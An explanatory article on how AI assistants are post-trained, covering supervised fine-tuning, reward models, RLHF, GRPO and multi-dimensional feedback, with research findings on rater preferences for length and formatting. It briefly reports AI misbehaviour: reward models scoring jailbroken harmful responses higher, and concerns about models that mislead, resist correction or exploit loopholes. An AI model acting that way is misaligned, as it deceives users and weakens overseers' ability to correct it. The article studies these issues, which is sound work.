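# Training AI assistants with feedback on several dimensions of behaviour

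## How a language model is trained to be an assistant

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that its developer has trained to hold conversations and carry out requests. The first phase of training, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text from a large collection of documents. In the second phase, post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good responses and then scores the model's own responses. The score usually expresses one overall judgment, either that the response is correct or that people prefer it to another. Training with feedback on several dimensions adds separate scores for aspects of behaviour such as tone, whether the model admits doubt, and whether it asks a question before starting work. Both approaches use largely the same training methods, which took their standard form between 2020 and 2022. Developers have since added new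 sources for the score.

### From continuing text to answering

After pretraining, all the model can do is assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a given text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the practice of post-training, describes a base model as continuing the user's text rather than answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if extending a list of questions. The model may well contain the answer, but nothing in its training so far has made an answer more likely than another question.

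Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good responses. The developer gathers requests paired with such responses, marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends with special tokens, and continues training on these conversations. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the response tokens count towards the loss, so it learns to write answers rather than users' questions. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods it reused for ChatGPT. The Allen Institute for AI used about a million examples, most of them synthetic, for Tülu 3, an open model it released in 2024.

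A demonstration shows one response that somebody thought was good, but not which of two decent responses is better or what to avoid. According to Lambert, the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), provides both kinds of information.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

RLHF begins when the SFT model writes several responses to the same prompt and a human rater ranks them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, each rater ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each pair records which response the rater preferred, but not by how much or why.

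The developer then trains a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response together. The Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices:

P(A is preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

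Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses to it, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the reward model's scores for them, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The logistic function σ turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. P is 0.5 if the two scores are equal, 0.73 if A scores one point higher than B, and 0.95 if A scores three points higher.

Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices people made. For each pair of responses, it minimises −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ). This loss is 0.31 when the preferred response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point, so pairs ranked wrongly change the model more than pairs ranked correctly. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would leave every probability unchanged. OpenAI therefore shifted the scale so that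 its human-written demonstrations had an average score of zero.

### Reinforcement learning and the drift penalty

With a reward model in hand, the developer no longer needs a person to judge each response. The model in training, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, receives a prompt and samples a complete response, known as a rollout. The reward model scores the rollout. An update then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The usual objective is to choose the policy that maximises

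E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

In this expression π is the policy, a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). E is the average over prompts from the training set and responses sampled from π, and r(x, y) is the reward. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one produced by SFT. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy moves towards responses that the starting model would rarely give. The constant β, zero or larger, sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

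The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It was trained on a limited set of comparisons, and a policy that moves far enough from its starting point may produce responses that score well but that no rater would like. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token for this reason. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy and trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.

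The results made the method standard. Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time.

### How "helpful" became the target

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), from OpenAI, applied the method to a single task. People compared summaries, and a policy was trained on the resulting reward model, so the scores were meant to measure how good a summary was. InstructGPT extended the method to whatever OpenAI's customers typed in, such as questions and requests for stories, rewrites or brainstorming, so the scores had to measure quality in a more general sense.

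OpenAI borrowed its criteria for a good assistant from Anthropic, where Askell and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that a helpful model helps users solve their task, an honest one does not fabricate information or mislead, and a harmless one does not cause physical, psychological or social harm. Anthropic continued the approach in 2022 and used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on early versions of Claude.

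InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Their instructions for the final evaluations asked them to judge whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless. "Truthful" had replaced "honest" because nobody could look inside the model to compare its statements with its beliefs. Helpfulness included using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, avoiding rambling, and asking for clarification if an instruction was too confusing. When the criteria conflicted, raters put helpfulness first while labelling the reward model's training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluations.

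In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, raters whose comparisons were used for training agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had found agreement of about 73% on comparisons of summaries, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's own researchers agreed on between 65% and 80% of those comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from unsettled criteria, not only carelessness. A reward model cannot do much better than its raters on such data. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters whose comparisons were not in the training data.

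The same evaluators also filled in a form for each output, recording among other things whether it made up facts, broke an explicit constraint or expressed a moral judgment. OpenAI used these ratings to evaluate its models, but trained the reward model only on the rankings.

### AI feedback and verifiable rewards

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts the budgets for such data at $100,000 to $1 million, which many open projects could not afford. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, called the judge, compares or scores the responses instead. Its preferences can train a reward model just as human ones do, or its score can serve directly as the reward, often guided by a rubric (a written list of criteria). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AI feedback as scalable but liable to inherit the judge's biases.

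The other addition is the verifiable reward, which does not depend on preferences. A program checks the outcome, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against tests. In the competitive programming tasks of the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a large open-weight model, a solution earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates from the work on Tülu 3 in late 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose training centred on large-scale reinforcement learning of this kind, and correctness joined preference as a main target of post-training.

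### GRPO: learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek had also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that most of this work builds on. GRPO drops PPO's second network. Instead, it samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them to find out whether each was better than expected.

Suppose the policy attempts a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once. The group's mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, in the form given in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which here is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) = 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.

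| Rollout | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the first rollout more probable and those of the other three less probable. As in PPO, a clipping rule limits how far any one batch can move the policy. GRPO's standard objective also keeps the KL penalty, but *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reports that many implementations omit it by setting β to zero.

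If two of the four answers had been right, the advantages would have been +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives a rare success a stronger push than a common one. Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to remove the division, since it gives extra weight to questions on which the rollouts nearly all agree. Lambert points out that removing it has a drawback, because those questions include the hardest ones, where a single correct attempt may be the most useful rollout in the batch.

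Now suppose all four answers are right. The mean reward is 1, so each reward minus the mean is 0, and the standard deviation is also 0. As *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains, implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the reward doesn't change the policy, even if the four answers differ in length or tone. The same happens when all four answers are wrong.

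Reinforcement learning of this kind relies on differences in reward between responses to the same question. For one part of Beam's training, the team therefore sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded the questions whose responses all earned the same reward. Training also can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the sampled responses, so the team first added a small number of examples to the SFT data for each principle it meant to train by reinforcement learning.

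### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

The three steps of 2022 (SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning) are now parts of a longer process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in production as a process in which developers keep revising the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models. DeepSeek's R1 went through SFT on reasoning examples, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and a second round of SFT on about 800,000 samples. Its last stage used checks to reward answers to reasoning problems, and reward models trained on preferences to reward responses to general requests.

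In 2026 many developers began to train separate specialist models for different domains and then merge them by on-policy distillation. In this method, a single student model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with this method. The specialists still go through fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

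This training takes a lot of computing power. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the share for post-training rises from 5% to 55%, while the share for pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

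Human preferences play a smaller and less direct part in these recipes than in InstructGPT. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, used no new human labels for its RLHF stage. Its reward was the score from an existing open reward model minus a penalty for long responses, so any human judgment in that stage reached the policy through a model someone else had trained. Beam merges two specialist models, one for agentic and reasoning tasks and one for what the *Beam Model Technical Report* calls alignment with human values. The second was trained with rewards from program checks, judges applying rubrics, and generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a score. The team calibrated the generative reward models against human judgments. People also evaluated the model regularly during training, and the team adjusted the criteria as training went on. It had to make trade-offs, because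 safety can conflict with following instructions, and helpfulness can conflict with accuracy.

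## What a reward for correct or preferred answers leaves undecided

An assistant that answers a request also has to decide whether to ask a question first or make an assumption, whether to admit ignorance or guess, and whether to write one line or a page. These choices about how to deal with the user, as distinct from the content of a correct answer, are interaction decisions. The table lists the main ones, each with two responses that a reasonable user might want.

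| Decision | Situation | One response | Another response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask or assume | "Book a table for Friday" | Asks how many people are coming | Books for two, as last time |
| Answer or abstain | "When did our village library open?" | Gives a best guess | Admits that it doesn't know |
| Agree or correct | A user wants better wording for a plan built on the wrong tax rate | Improves the wording | Points out the tax rate first |
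| Refuse or help in part | A user wants to unlock a dead relative's phone | Declines | Explains the manufacturer's procedure for heirs |
| How much to say | "Can I freeze cooked rice?" | "Yes, if you cool it quickly" | Three paragraphs on food safety |
| What tone to take | "My code is broken AGAIN" | Sympathises, then fixes it | Just fixes it |
| Act or wait | While fixing one bug, the assistant finds another | Fixes both | Mentions the second and waits |

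Often both responses are equally correct. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) shows several models explaining the abbreviation HTTP. All are correct, but GPT-5.5 is brief, a Claude model writes more than the others, and the Claude and Mistral models add bold text and emojis. A check against the known answer would give them all full marks.

A model can also get more facts right than another and still be less likable. For *LikeBench* (2025), Rahman, Sun and colleagues had a language model play users with different preferences, including how long they liked answers to be, how much initiative they wanted and how they felt about clarifying questions. Qwen3 remembered more facts per user than DeepSeek R1 (43 against 17) and remembered them more accurately (93% against 86%), but the simulated users scored DeepSeek R1 28% higher for likability.

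### Two correct files and one reward

Suppose a user uploads a list of customers and writes "clean up this spreadsheet". One rollout asks whether to merge duplicate entries or delete them, gets an answer from a user simulator, and does the work. Another assumes the user wants them merged and starts at once. Both deliver a correct file, so both get a correctness reward of 1. If every rollout in the group succeeds, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from this request.

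Failures elsewhere in the group don't necessarily help the model learn whether to ask. If two rollouts ask and two guess, and one of each pair produces a broken file, each pair gets one advantage of +1 and one of −1. The update favours whatever distinguishes a good file from a broken one, but its effects for and against asking cancel out.

Rewarding correctness also trains a model to ask more or fewer questions if asking affects correctness. If guesses are sometimes wrong and someone can answer, rollouts that ask will succeed more often and become more probable. If the training task has nobody to answer, a rollout that stops to ask delivers no file, gets a reward of 0 and becomes less probable, even if a real user would have welcomed the question. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 41% of the general tool-use tasks that Reflection built for Beam contained a single user message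 and left the model to work alone. The other 59% had a simulated user who could answer questions. Correctness rewards also discourage a model from saying "I don't know", because that answer is never correct and a guess sometimes is.

The reward determines some of the assistant's decisions about how to interact with the user, but only through their effect on the outcome that the program checks. It doesn't account for the minute the user spends on a question, or the user's unease at not knowing what the assistant assumed.

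### How a behaviour spreads during training

Reflection's team borrowed from population genetics to predict what happens to a behaviour during reinforcement learning. Let p be the share of rollouts that show the behaviour, such as asking first, and let Ā be their mean advantage. Since each rollout pushes the policy towards itself in proportion to its advantage, the behaviour's log-weight grows in each batch by

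Δθ = κη · p · Ā

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. Now let g be the behaviour's selective advantage: the number of within-group standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. Advantages within a group average zero, so rollouts with the behaviour have a mean advantage of (1 − p)g and those without it have −pg. The first kind pushes the behaviour up by κη · p(1 − p)g and the second pushes the alternatives down by the same amount. Together they give

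dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · p(1 − p)

Here L is the log-odds of the behaviour, log(p / (1 − p)), and t is training time in batches. A behaviour becomes more common if g is positive and dies out if g is negative. If g is near zero, the behaviour stays "frozen", as the team puts it, at the frequency it had after SFT.

Suppose that the SFT model in the spreadsheet example asks first in 20% of its rollouts. If asking and guessing succeed equally often, g is zero, and the equation predicts that the finished assistant will still ask in 20% of cases. The people who wrote the SFT examples have then in effect decided how often it asks, perhaps without considering it. If asking leads to a correct file 90% of the time and guessing 70%, g is about 0.46 and asking becomes more common. The increase is slower if asking starts out rare. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 at a frequency of 20% and about 0.01 at 1%, so with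 the same g, the log-odds of asking grow about sixteen times more slowly at 1%.

To use the equation, the team measured p and g at the start of reinforcement learning from a few dozen scored groups, and fitted κη once, on a single completed run. The first test used a companion equation, dR/dt = κη · σ_R, which predicts that the reward R rises in proportion to its standard deviation within groups, and so levels off when rollouts stop differing. Across 318 runs, the predicted gain in each component of the reward correlated with the actual gain at r = 0.79. A simpler predictor, based only on the best score the model could reach in k attempts, had a correlation of r = 0.46. Because these correlations concern rewards, they are only indirect evidence about how often a behaviour occurs. In a second, more direct test, the behaviour equation used the same constant and predicted whether particular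 misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The team then used these predictions to design filters and reward changes against habits like rigid templates and needless markdown formatting.

Reflection's work isn't the only support for the general form of the rule. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for GRPO with error-free rewards, in which probability shifts from types of response with below-average reward to types with above-average reward.

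### Why a tie can still produce a winner

The prediction that neutral behaviours don't change holds only on average. Suppose two of four rollouts ask and two guess, and each has an even chance of success. One time in 16, both that ask succeed and both that guess fail, so GRPO makes asking more probable even though it didn't improve the chance of success. The opposite result is equally likely, but nothing returns the policy to its starting point after each change, so the probability of asking follows a random walk. If it falls almost to zero, no rollout asks any more and training can't bring the behaviour back.

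*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) works this out with another equation from population genetics. Under GRPO, the balance between equally rewarded solutions is fragile, and sampling noise shifts the policy among them until one or a few dominate. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. In an experiment for *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), a small policy could choose between three correct tokens. GRPO kept the total probability of a correct choice high but concentrated it on one token, even when all three started with equal probability.

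When two outcomes earn the same reward, training may also favour the one the policy already samples more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid in which 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 to another, with the same reward for both. GRPO came to reach the first outcome nearly 100% of the time. The paper attributes this to the more frequently sampled outcome contributing more to each update.

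These tasks are artificial and much smaller than a conversation. Large batches, short runs and a KL penalty should all slow the drift. Reflection kept the runs for its alignment model short, so "frozen" may be a fair approximation for Beam. But in a long run without a KL penalty, an assistant that guessed in 80% of cases could come to guess in all of them, even though no reward favoured guessing.

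### What one vote can record

A preference vote breaks the tie, because the rater normally has to pick one of the two spreadsheets. The rollout that guessed may have been quicker, sounded more certain and ended with a neatly formatted summary. A vote for that rollout is a single bit, so it doesn't show which of these differences the vote was based on.

Many votes can separate the effects of different features, as long as the features vary independently. If some quick responses are plainly formatted and some slow ones are neatly formatted, a reward model can estimate how much speed and formatting each contribute. But it can't learn anything about a feature on which the two responses in a pair never differ. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call the features that do differ the dataset's measurable preferences. They identified these features by training a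 sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each pair's difference down into a few recognisable features.

In two of their datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction to start a conversation about their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, which differed in substance, such as whether they raised environmental issues. The people who assembled the response pairs therefore determined which decisions the votes could inform before anyone voted. For example, if both responses to "clean up this spreadsheet" always guess what the user wants, the policy can't learn to ask from the votes, however many there are.

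Raters also want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments behind two datasets that had published only combined ones. Setting aside slight preferences, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers then identified the causes in samples of the disputed pairs. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the sampled pairs from the first dataset and 44% from the second, format in 20% and 32%, a request open to several readings in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the responses in 14% and 24%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to interpret the request and present the answer, and more careful raters would not have removed it.

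Standard reward models don't reveal this disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on the votes, the gap between the two responses' scores was about as large in disputed pairs as in pairs on which raters agreed, and it predicted disagreement slightly worse than chance. An AI judge was little better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. It picked a winner in 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones in the first dataset, and in 57.3% and 64.6% in the second. When requests were ambiguous, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that answered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user which one was meant.

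### Pooled votes as an election

If raters disagree and training pools their votes, whose wishes does the reward follow? Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method acts like a voting rule known as the Borda count. They define the Borda count of a response a as

BC(a) = average over all responses b of P(a is preferred to b)

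where P is the probability that a randomly chosen rater, applying whatever criterion that rater uses, prefers a. The theorem states that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss gives a a higher score than b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b). It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

This can differ from what most raters want. Take three responses to the spreadsheet request: asking a question first, guessing with a short reply, and guessing with a long, padded reply. Suppose 60% of raters rank them in that order. The other 40% dislike questions so much that they rank the short guess first, the padded guess second and asking last. The table shows how often each response wins against the other two. Leaving out each response's comparison with itself doesn't affect the ranking.

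| Response | Against asking | Against the short guess | Against the padded guess | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Guess, short reply | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Guess, padded reply | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short guess gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer the question. Without the padded guess, the question wins by 60% to 40%, even though no rater's preferences have changed. The result depends on a bad response that happened to be in the comparison set.

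The second difficulty is that votes don't record how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their votes makes the chatbot mention it less. This saves the majority a few seconds, but a minority may never find out how to pay for college. Mentioning the grant would bring more benefit overall, but votes give a small annoyance and a large loss the same weight. The researchers note that equal weighting can be an advantage, since it would be dangerous to let a few people with extreme preferences dominate. They also show that the ranking learned from votes matches average benefit if the differences between raters behave like evenly distributed noise. In general, though, no method can recover average benefit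 from comparisons alone, however many it has.

The theorem also covers raters who apply different criteria. The researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which half of the votes were for the more helpful response and half for the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The model trained on harmlessness votes scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of cases, and the one trained on helpfulness votes did so in 52.4%. The model trained on both did so in 25.1%, a compromise between the two aims that nobody had chosen.

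### What preference data rewards

The theorem describes how votes combine, and other studies have looked at what the votes favour. For each pair of responses in a preference dataset, Findeis and colleagues had a language model mark which one showed a given trait more, for example which was more confident. They then compared these marks with the human votes, using a measure called strength:

strength = κ × relevance

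Relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows the trait more. Within those pairs, κ measures how far the votes agree with the trait beyond chance, and equals twice the agreement rate minus one. If 60% of pairs differ in verbosity and the more verbose response wins 64% of those, κ is 0.28 and strength is 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.17. Strength ranges from −1 to 1.

The researchers applied this to 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote. Movva and colleagues instead measured how much a feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant. The two sets of results correspond to several of the interaction decisions.

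| Behaviour | Strength in Chatbot Arena (Findeis and colleagues) | Change in win rate, in percentage points (Movva and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | +0.17 | +19 (Chatbot Arena) |
| Greater length | +0.16 | held constant |
| Confident statements | +0.10 | −8 for definitive opinions (PRISM) |
| Admitting limits or uncertainty | −0.05 | −14, including evasive answers (HH-RLHF) |
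| Refusing | −0.05 | −31 (Chatbot Arena) |
| Asking the user something | −0.03 for a closing question | +7 for advising without asking (HH-RLHF) |

The columns look far apart on refusals because strength also reflects how often a trait distinguishes the two responses, and refusals are fairly rare. Similarly, both responses may have been equally accurate in many pairs, so the strength of 0.11 for factual correctness doesn't mean that visitors cared more about formatting than truth. All of these figures are correlations. People may have disliked the particular questions that models asked rather than being asked at all, but a reward model can still learn to penalise questions in general.

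The datasets contradict each other on other points. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. In PRISM, raters disliked definitive opinions but disliked a refusal to give any opinion even more (−14 points). Developers commonly mix such datasets, so the proportions can determine whether the assistant jokes.

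Findeis and colleagues found that experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo showed the same leanings when they labelled the MultiPref dataset, though the leanings were stronger in some groups. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert votes, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert votes, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the PRISM data to examine whether people know that they reward these things. The 1,396 participants in their analysis first rated how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's responses, such as factuality, helpfulness and safety. They then held several conversations, in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers and compares only answers to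 the same message.

The strongest predictor of a high score was length, which did not appear in the survey. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjustment for which model wrote it and where it appeared on the screen. Relevance to the message added 3.69 points to the score and lists and headings added 1.93, while refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered it by 2.14. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

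Participants' stated priorities predicted their ratings, by 0.93 points, when Chen and colleagues measured each model's qualities by other participants' impressions of it. People who cared about factuality, for example, favoured models that others had found factual. Participants who gave a quality high priority did not reward the matching feature of the text significantly more (0.09 points on average, with a standard error of 0.08), but most of those features were poor measures of the qualities. The number of names and figures in an answer, for instance, had little to do with whether people found it factual. Longer answers also struck people as more factual, so some of the reward for length may be a reward for apparent substance.

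Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, but this wasn't apparent from their abstract priorities. A developer who wants to know how long an assistant's answers should be would do better to ask people about length than to infer it from how much they value "helpfulness".

### Is the preference for length a bias?

PRISM's answers had a median of only 57 words, and an extra sentence may well be useful in an answer that short. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that raters tended to choose the longer response across several ways of collecting preferences, and that RLHF can greatly amplify a slight bias in the data.

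AI judges also favour longer answers. In the medical evaluations of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), when the same judge ranked answers to the same question, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. In six-turn conversations, the difference was 3.00 places.

Separating length from quality is hard. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs designed to be of higher or lower quality, and in 99.3% of comparisons the better one was also longer. Human raters picked the better one 66.9% of the time, but either its quality or its length could explain this. The researchers then reversed the lengths and brought raters back to judge the same pairs again, but concluded that they still couldn't isolate a length bias, because rewriting an output to a new length may also change its quality.

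*Reward Bias Substitution* describes two simple corrections that weakened the link between reward and response length. Both made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters had favoured the longer response. A user who asks for a detailed travel plan wants a long answer, and a blanket correction reduces the reward for giving one.

### Would a better overall preference be enough?

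One could reply that all of this calls for better preference data and larger reward models, and that separate dimensions are unnecessary. A person choosing between two responses already weighs tone, length, honesty and initiative together, in context, and a list of dimensions will always leave something out. On this view, a reward model that predicted such choices perfectly would reward asking a question when users want one and doing the work when they want it done.

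Some of the evidence supports this. The features that Movva and colleagues extracted gave only 67% of the improvement over chance that an ordinary reward model gave on the same votes, so people were responding to things the features missed. Chen and colleagues tried to predict how participants would rank answers in new conversations. Personal information about a participant raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better statistical model of everyone's pooled ratings raised it by 1.11, so the pooled ratings contained information that a simpler model had missed.

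But predicting votes better only helps if the votes favour the right behaviour, and raters can't judge behaviour they can't see. Someone who compares two replies about a spreadsheet without opening the files will miss that one reply merged two customers with the same name. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the responses that won more comparisons were longer and tended to score worse on the criteria that mattered most for safety. A reward model that predicted those preferences perfectly would tend to give the less safe answers higher scores.

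An overall preference could settle the spreadsheet case under fairly demanding conditions. The comparisons would have to include questions and guesses for both vague and clear requests. Raters would have to see the finished files and how long each took, and broadly agree on how to weigh one against the other. If they don't agree, a more accurate reward model matches the Borda count of their preferences more closely.

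Movva and colleagues tested the effect of correcting a reward model on one dimension of behaviour. They trained the model on votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors had often favoured harmful content over a refusal. On a standard safety test with four options per question, it chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers then reversed up to 1,000 votes on the pairs where this pattern was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and its scores on other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

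## Choosing the dimensions and collecting ratings on them

Before a developer can reward one aspect of an assistant's behaviour, someone has to define it and get people or models to score it consistently. Developers have drawn their dimensions from quite different sources, and ratings on different dimensions are often more correlated than the dimensions' names suggest.

### Where the dimensions come from

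An early scheme came from DeepMind, which trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, divided the aims of being helpful, correct and harmless into 23 rules. They based most of the helpfulness rules on mistakes that an untrained version often made. That version rarely produced harmful language unless provoked, so they took the harm rules from published research on harmful language, then looked for conversations in which the model would break them. An in-house lawyer helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice.

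The chip company NVIDIA chose five attributes for *HelpSteer* (2023): helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It wanted to fill a gap left by Open Assistant, an earlier dataset built by volunteers, whose ratings for quality, creativity and humour are of little use for judging a summary of a long business document. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five attributes and improved how people rated them. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 datasets of 2025 collected overall preferences and written comments instead.

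In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI defined fifteen "beneficial traits" in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They based the traits on concerns in the research literature about AI that misleads people, resists correction, exploits loopholes or serves one user at others' expense. They call the list a starting point, not a complete account of good behaviour.

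Reflection's scheme for Beam, published in November 2026, adds an order of priority. The *Beam Model Technical Report* places safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant in the first tier, which no instruction may override. The second tier contains accuracy and instruction following. The third contains helpfulness, as a set of defaults that apply unless someone asks for something else. To measure conversation quality, Reflection had raters score nine attributes, which cut across the tiers.

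| Scheme | Source of the dimensions | Dimensions | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow (DeepMind, 2022) | Research on harm, legal advice, an earlier version's mistakes | 23 rules | A person decides whether a conversation breaks a given rule |
| HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA, 2023–24) | Gaps in an earlier dataset | 5 attributes | People score each attribute from 0 to 4 |
| Beneficial traits (OpenAI, 2026) | Concerns in alignment research | 15 traits | A grader applies criteria specific to each conversation |
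| Beam (Reflection, 2026) | The company's own principles | 3 tiers of principles, 9 attributes | People score each attribute on a five-point scale and choose between two responses |

### Wording that raters can apply

The schemes overlap most on honesty and least on how to handle an unclear request. The next table gives the wording that three of them use for interaction decisions.

| Decision | Sparrow | OpenAI's traits | Beam |
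|---|---|---|---|
| Ask or assume | "Do not make assumptions about the user" | Bounded initiative: moving an ambiguous task forward in steps that someone can review and reverse | Intent understanding: interpreting the request correctly, including implicit needs |
| Admit doubt | Only make statements "that could plausibly be true" | Truthfulness: staying with "the strongest supportable claim" | Correctness: accurate, with confidence or uncertainty "expressed appropriately" |
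| How much to say | No unnecessary repetition | Dense usefulness: high practical value within tight limits on length | Focus: no "tangents, filler or repetition" |
| Tone | No insults, threats or harassment | De-escalatory firmness: staying calm in a conflict without giving in | Tone: "not robotic, preachy, sycophantic or condescending" |
| Act or wait | No claims to have acted in the real world | Bounded initiative again | Proactivity: anticipating needs "without overstepping" |

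HelpSteer has no attribute for most of these decisions. It does have one for length, called verbosity, which NVIDIA defines as the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for. A score of 4 is not better than a score of 2, so someone still has to decide how much verbosity to reward. Beam's "focus" question includes that decision, so raters make it for each response.

Glaese and colleagues kept their rules short and made each one understandable on its own, because a rater might see only one rule in a task. Reflection lets raters mark safety, constraint following and proactivity as not applicable. Without that option, a rater judging the proactivity of a one-line factual answer would have to invent a score, probably based on how good the answer seemed overall.

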